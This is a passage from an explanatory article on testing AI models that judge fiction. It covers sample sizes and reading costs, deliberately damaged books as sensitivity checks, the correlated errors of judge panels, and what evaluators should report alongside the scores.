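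A judge also has to be more accurate than simple alternatives, such as the program that always picked the longer story and was right on 67% of the same pairs. The judge was right and the program wrong on 44 pairs, and the reverse happened on 40. A split of 44 to 40 could easily be chance, and the other 216 pairs don't show which is more accurate because both were right or both were wrong.

The same reasoning gives the number of pairs needed to tell a judge with 68% accuracy from one with 73%. If d is the share of pairs on which exactly one of the two judges is right, then for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level,

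pairs needed ≈ 7.84 × d / (difference in accuracy)²

With d at 25%, that comes to 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 780 pairs. Judges that make similar mistakes have a lower d and need fewer pairs, about 470 if d is 15%. Testing each judge on its own set of pairs would take about 1,300 pairs per judge.

The table shows what 780 pairs would cost with one reader per pair, assuming a reading speed of 250 words a minute and pay of $15 an hour.

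| Texts | Words per text | Reading hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 550 | 57 | $860 |
| Chapters | 2,600 | 270 | $4,100 |
| Novels | 90,000 | 9,400 | $140,000 |

Using each novel in several pairs reduces the reading time. Forty novels can be combined into 780 pairs, and one person could read them in 240 hours. But each book would then appear in 39 pairs, so one unusual book could shift the result. The standard-error formula for Kendall's tau gives a margin of error of about 11 points with 40 novels, compared with 3 points for 780 pairs of different books. With 150 novels, the size of Yang and Jin's test set, the margin is about 5 points, similar to that of 300 separate pairs. Reading the 150 novels once takes 900 hours, compared with 3,600 for the separate pairs. Reusing books this way requires the readers' scores to be comparable from book to book.

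How precise a test must be also depends on the decision it informs. *When Stories Evolve* (2026), a benchmark of stories that unfold in simulated worlds, compared the majority verdict of three judges with human labels on whether 120 stories contradicted themselves. Accuracy was 85.7%, with an interval of 81.3% to 90.1%. The researchers use this result to assess the benchmark's aggregate measures, which is less demanding than picking one manuscript. It is also easier to agree on whether a story contradicts itself than on how good it is.

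### Damaging a book on purpose

A developer can test a judge without readers' judgments by damaging a book in a known way and checking whether its score falls. Researchers have long done this with short texts. *OpenMEVA* (2021) tested automatic measures by adding faults to human-written stories, such as repetition and events in an impossible order. *BabelJudge* (2026) cuts off the end of a text, shuffles its sentences or pads it with repeated ones.

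For a novel, the tests might look like this:

| Change | How to make it | What the judge should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled chapters | Reorder the middle chapters and renumber them | Effects that come before their causes |
| Contradicted fact | Give a character a living brother in chapter 30 who died in chapter 2 | A conflict across a long distance |
| Swapped ending | Use the last chapter of another novel in the same genre, with the names changed | A conflict that never resolves |
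| Padded scenes | Add sentences that repeat what has just happened | Extra words without content |
| Harmless edit | Change the line breaks, or rename a minor character throughout | Nothing |

*Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) tests judges with edits that should reverse a verdict and, as a control, with harmless edits that should not change it, such as a new layout or a paraphrase. In fiction, a paraphrase is not harmless because it changes the prose being judged.

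Nobody seems to have published this full set of tests on novels. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) did something similar with short passages by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Virginia Woolf, F. Scott Fitzgerald and George Orwell, rewriting each passage by hand in six ways. DeepSeek R1 scored every version out of ten in five runs, and a second model, QwQ, scored each version once.

| Change to the passage | Average fall, DeepSeek R1 | Average fall, QwQ |
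|---|---|---|
| Plainer vocabulary | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Imagery removed | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Uniform short sentences | 1.99 | 1.20 |
| Neutral voice | 2.34 | 4.50 |
| Simpler sentence structure | 2.78 | 3.20 |
| All of these | 5.64 | 3.80 |

Every kind of damage lowered the average score, but the effect varied greatly between authors. Making the voice neutral lowered Woolf's score by 5.7 points and Orwell's by 0.4. DeepSeek R1's reasoning often included praise for precise word choice, yet replacements such as "mean" for "spiteful" had little effect on its scores. No readers scored the passages, so it is unclear whether a 0.41-point penalty is too small. QwQ's results are also less reliable, because making the voice neutral lowered its scores more than making all the changes together.

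Using famous books is also a problem. DeepSeek R1 had recognised Morrison, García Márquez and Woolf in an earlier part of the study, so it may have given lower scores because the damaged text differed from passages it had memorised. A developer should damage books that are unlikely to be in the judge's training data.

Wan and Chen planted 120 contradictions in much longer fiction, using model-written stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words. The two conflicting statements were up to 101,000 words apart. When asked to look for contradictions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported 119 of the 120 under the right category. A weaker judge found 93% in stories of up to 20,000 words but only 53% in those of 50,000 words or more. A strong judge can therefore connect two distant passages, even though judges that read a whole book seem to list only some of its errors.

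The planted statements were conspicuous, however. In 24 control cases, Wan and Chen inserted two statements that agreed with each other. The judge still reported a contradiction of the targeted type in six cases and some kind of error in 19, mostly a change of style caused by the insertion. A judge that objects to almost any insertion will flag almost every planted error, whether or not it recognizes the contradiction.

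These judges were checking for errors. A judge that gives an overall score might miss a contradiction, or detect it without lowering the score. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small model judged 493 pairs of chat answers. In each pair, one answer was written to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it. The model's verdict changed in the intended direction in only 37.7% of pairs and in the wrong direction in 17.8%.

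Testing 20 average-length novels, each in its original form and its five altered versions, would take about 14.5 million tokens per run. If a type of damage had no effect, the score should fall in about half the books. A fall in 15 of the 20 would be hard to attribute to chance, because chance alone produces a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. The fall should also be larger than both the change after a harmless edit and the variation between two runs on the original.

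The form in which the judge receives the book limits which kinds of damage it can detect. A 1,000-word summary will probably show a swapped ending but hide padding, and the model that writes the summary may put shuffled chapters back in order. The developer should therefore make a new summary of each damaged version, using the normal summary method.

Passing these tests shows that a judge is sensitive to faults, but not that it has good taste, because each test compares a book only with a worse copy of itself. It could still score a tidy, forgettable mystery higher than a moving family saga that gets a date wrong. Failing a test is more informative. If a judge gives a conventional thriller the same score after someone shuffles its chapters, it isn't assessing the plot, and the developer can reject it before paying any readers.

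### Panels of judges

Developers often combine several judges and take the majority verdict. If each judge is right on 68% of pairs and their errors are independent, a panel of three is right on 76% and a panel of nine on 87%. If they all make the same mistakes, nine judges are still right on 68%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real panels fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate logically, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on its size, k, and the average correlation between its judges' errors, ρ:

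effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6 independent ones. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with the 94% predicted for independent judges. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

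The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one dataset and better on two others. But Kohli identified the best judge from the same answers used to score it, and the best judge was not always the same model. A developer who doesn't know which judge is best may still benefit from a panel, because a panel reduces the risk of relying on a bad judge.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a lower error correlation of 0.21 in another panel, which made its ten judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was higher among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons between systems, one system seemed significantly better only when the analysis ignored the shared errors. Hossain et al. recommend using a small set of trusted labels to measure these errors and choose the voting method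 before applying it to new data.

Asking the same model repeatedly usually adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the errors in repeated votes by Qwen3 judges correlated at 0.94 to 0.97, so five votes were little more informative than one. For MiniMax judges, the correlations were about 0.7. Repetition still helps measure how stable a judge is.

Averaging a panel's scores therefore reduces the biases of individual judges but not the biases they share. If one judge in five favours its own family's stories by 10 points, the panel's average favours them by 2. If all five overrate ornate prose by 10 points, so does the average. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges from all four families it tested favoured their own family, so the choice of judges can affect a panel's result. None of these four studies used fiction, where the correlations could be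 higher or lower.

Agreement among model judges can be misleading. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 analyse freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three law students and three language models then rated how thorough each step of its analysis was. The models agreed with one another more than the students did (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the students), but each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33).

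The scale partly explains the contrast. The students' ratings clustered near the top, and 87% of them were within one point of each other, which left little variation for calculating alpha. A narrow range also tends to weaken correlations. On conciseness, the models agreed with each other no better than the students did (0.08 and 0.11). Both groups ranked the three prompts given to GPT-5.4 in the same order. The models could therefore compare the prompts overall, but their agreement with each other was poor evidence that they had rated a particular analysis as the students would.

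Asking several judges about separate attributes may work better than having them vote on a winner. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses to general requests, both overall and on 87 attributes such as clarity and detail. When two judges chose different overall winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons analysed. That figure excludes two judges with severe position bias and any comparison in which either judge changed its answer when the responses were swapped. Much of the disagreement over winners seemed to come from how the judges weighted the attributes.

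Cao and colleagues then kept each judge's attribute verdicts and learned new weights for them from reference labels. Average accuracy rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, though the gain was only 4.0 points without one dataset with unusually clear differences in style. With 256 labels per dataset, learning new weights worked better than fine-tuning for all four judges they tested.

For fiction, a developer could ask the judge which of two stories has the more surprising ending or the plainer prose, then learn from a few hundred reader verdicts how much each quality matters to those readers. With whole novels, the list of qualities would have to be short. Asking about 87 of them separately, with the novels shown in both orders, would take 42 million tokens per pair of average novels, while asking about six would take about 3 million.

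### What to report with the scores

*LLJ Cards* consists of 45 questions on five cards, covering the context, the criteria, the trial phase, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge. Chehbouni and colleagues ask for the model's version, date of use and sampling settings, the full prompt, and how the final score is calculated. They also ask which other models and prompts the developer tried, what the criteria miss and whose values they reflect. They based the cards on a review of practice in summarisation, safety and data labelling, and did not test whether using them improves evaluations.

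Long fiction needs some additions. A report should state whether the judge read the whole book, single chapters or a summary, and which model wrote the summary. It should give results by length and genre, and describe the readers. For the invented judge, a short statement might be:

"We gave the judge both stories in each pair in full, in both orders. It agreed with a regular romance reader on 204 of 300 pairs (68%, 95% interval 63% to 73%). Two such readers agreed with each other on 75 of 100 pairs. Always choosing the longer story would have scored 67%. We chose the prompt from six candidates, using separate pairs. We have not tested the judge on stories longer than 2,000 words."

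The date of use matters because companies can change or withdraw a model without notice. A developer can keep a fixed set of pairs and rerun the judge on them after every update. If more verdicts change than usually changed between two runs of the old version, the earlier accuracy figure no longer applies, and the new version needs its own test against readers.
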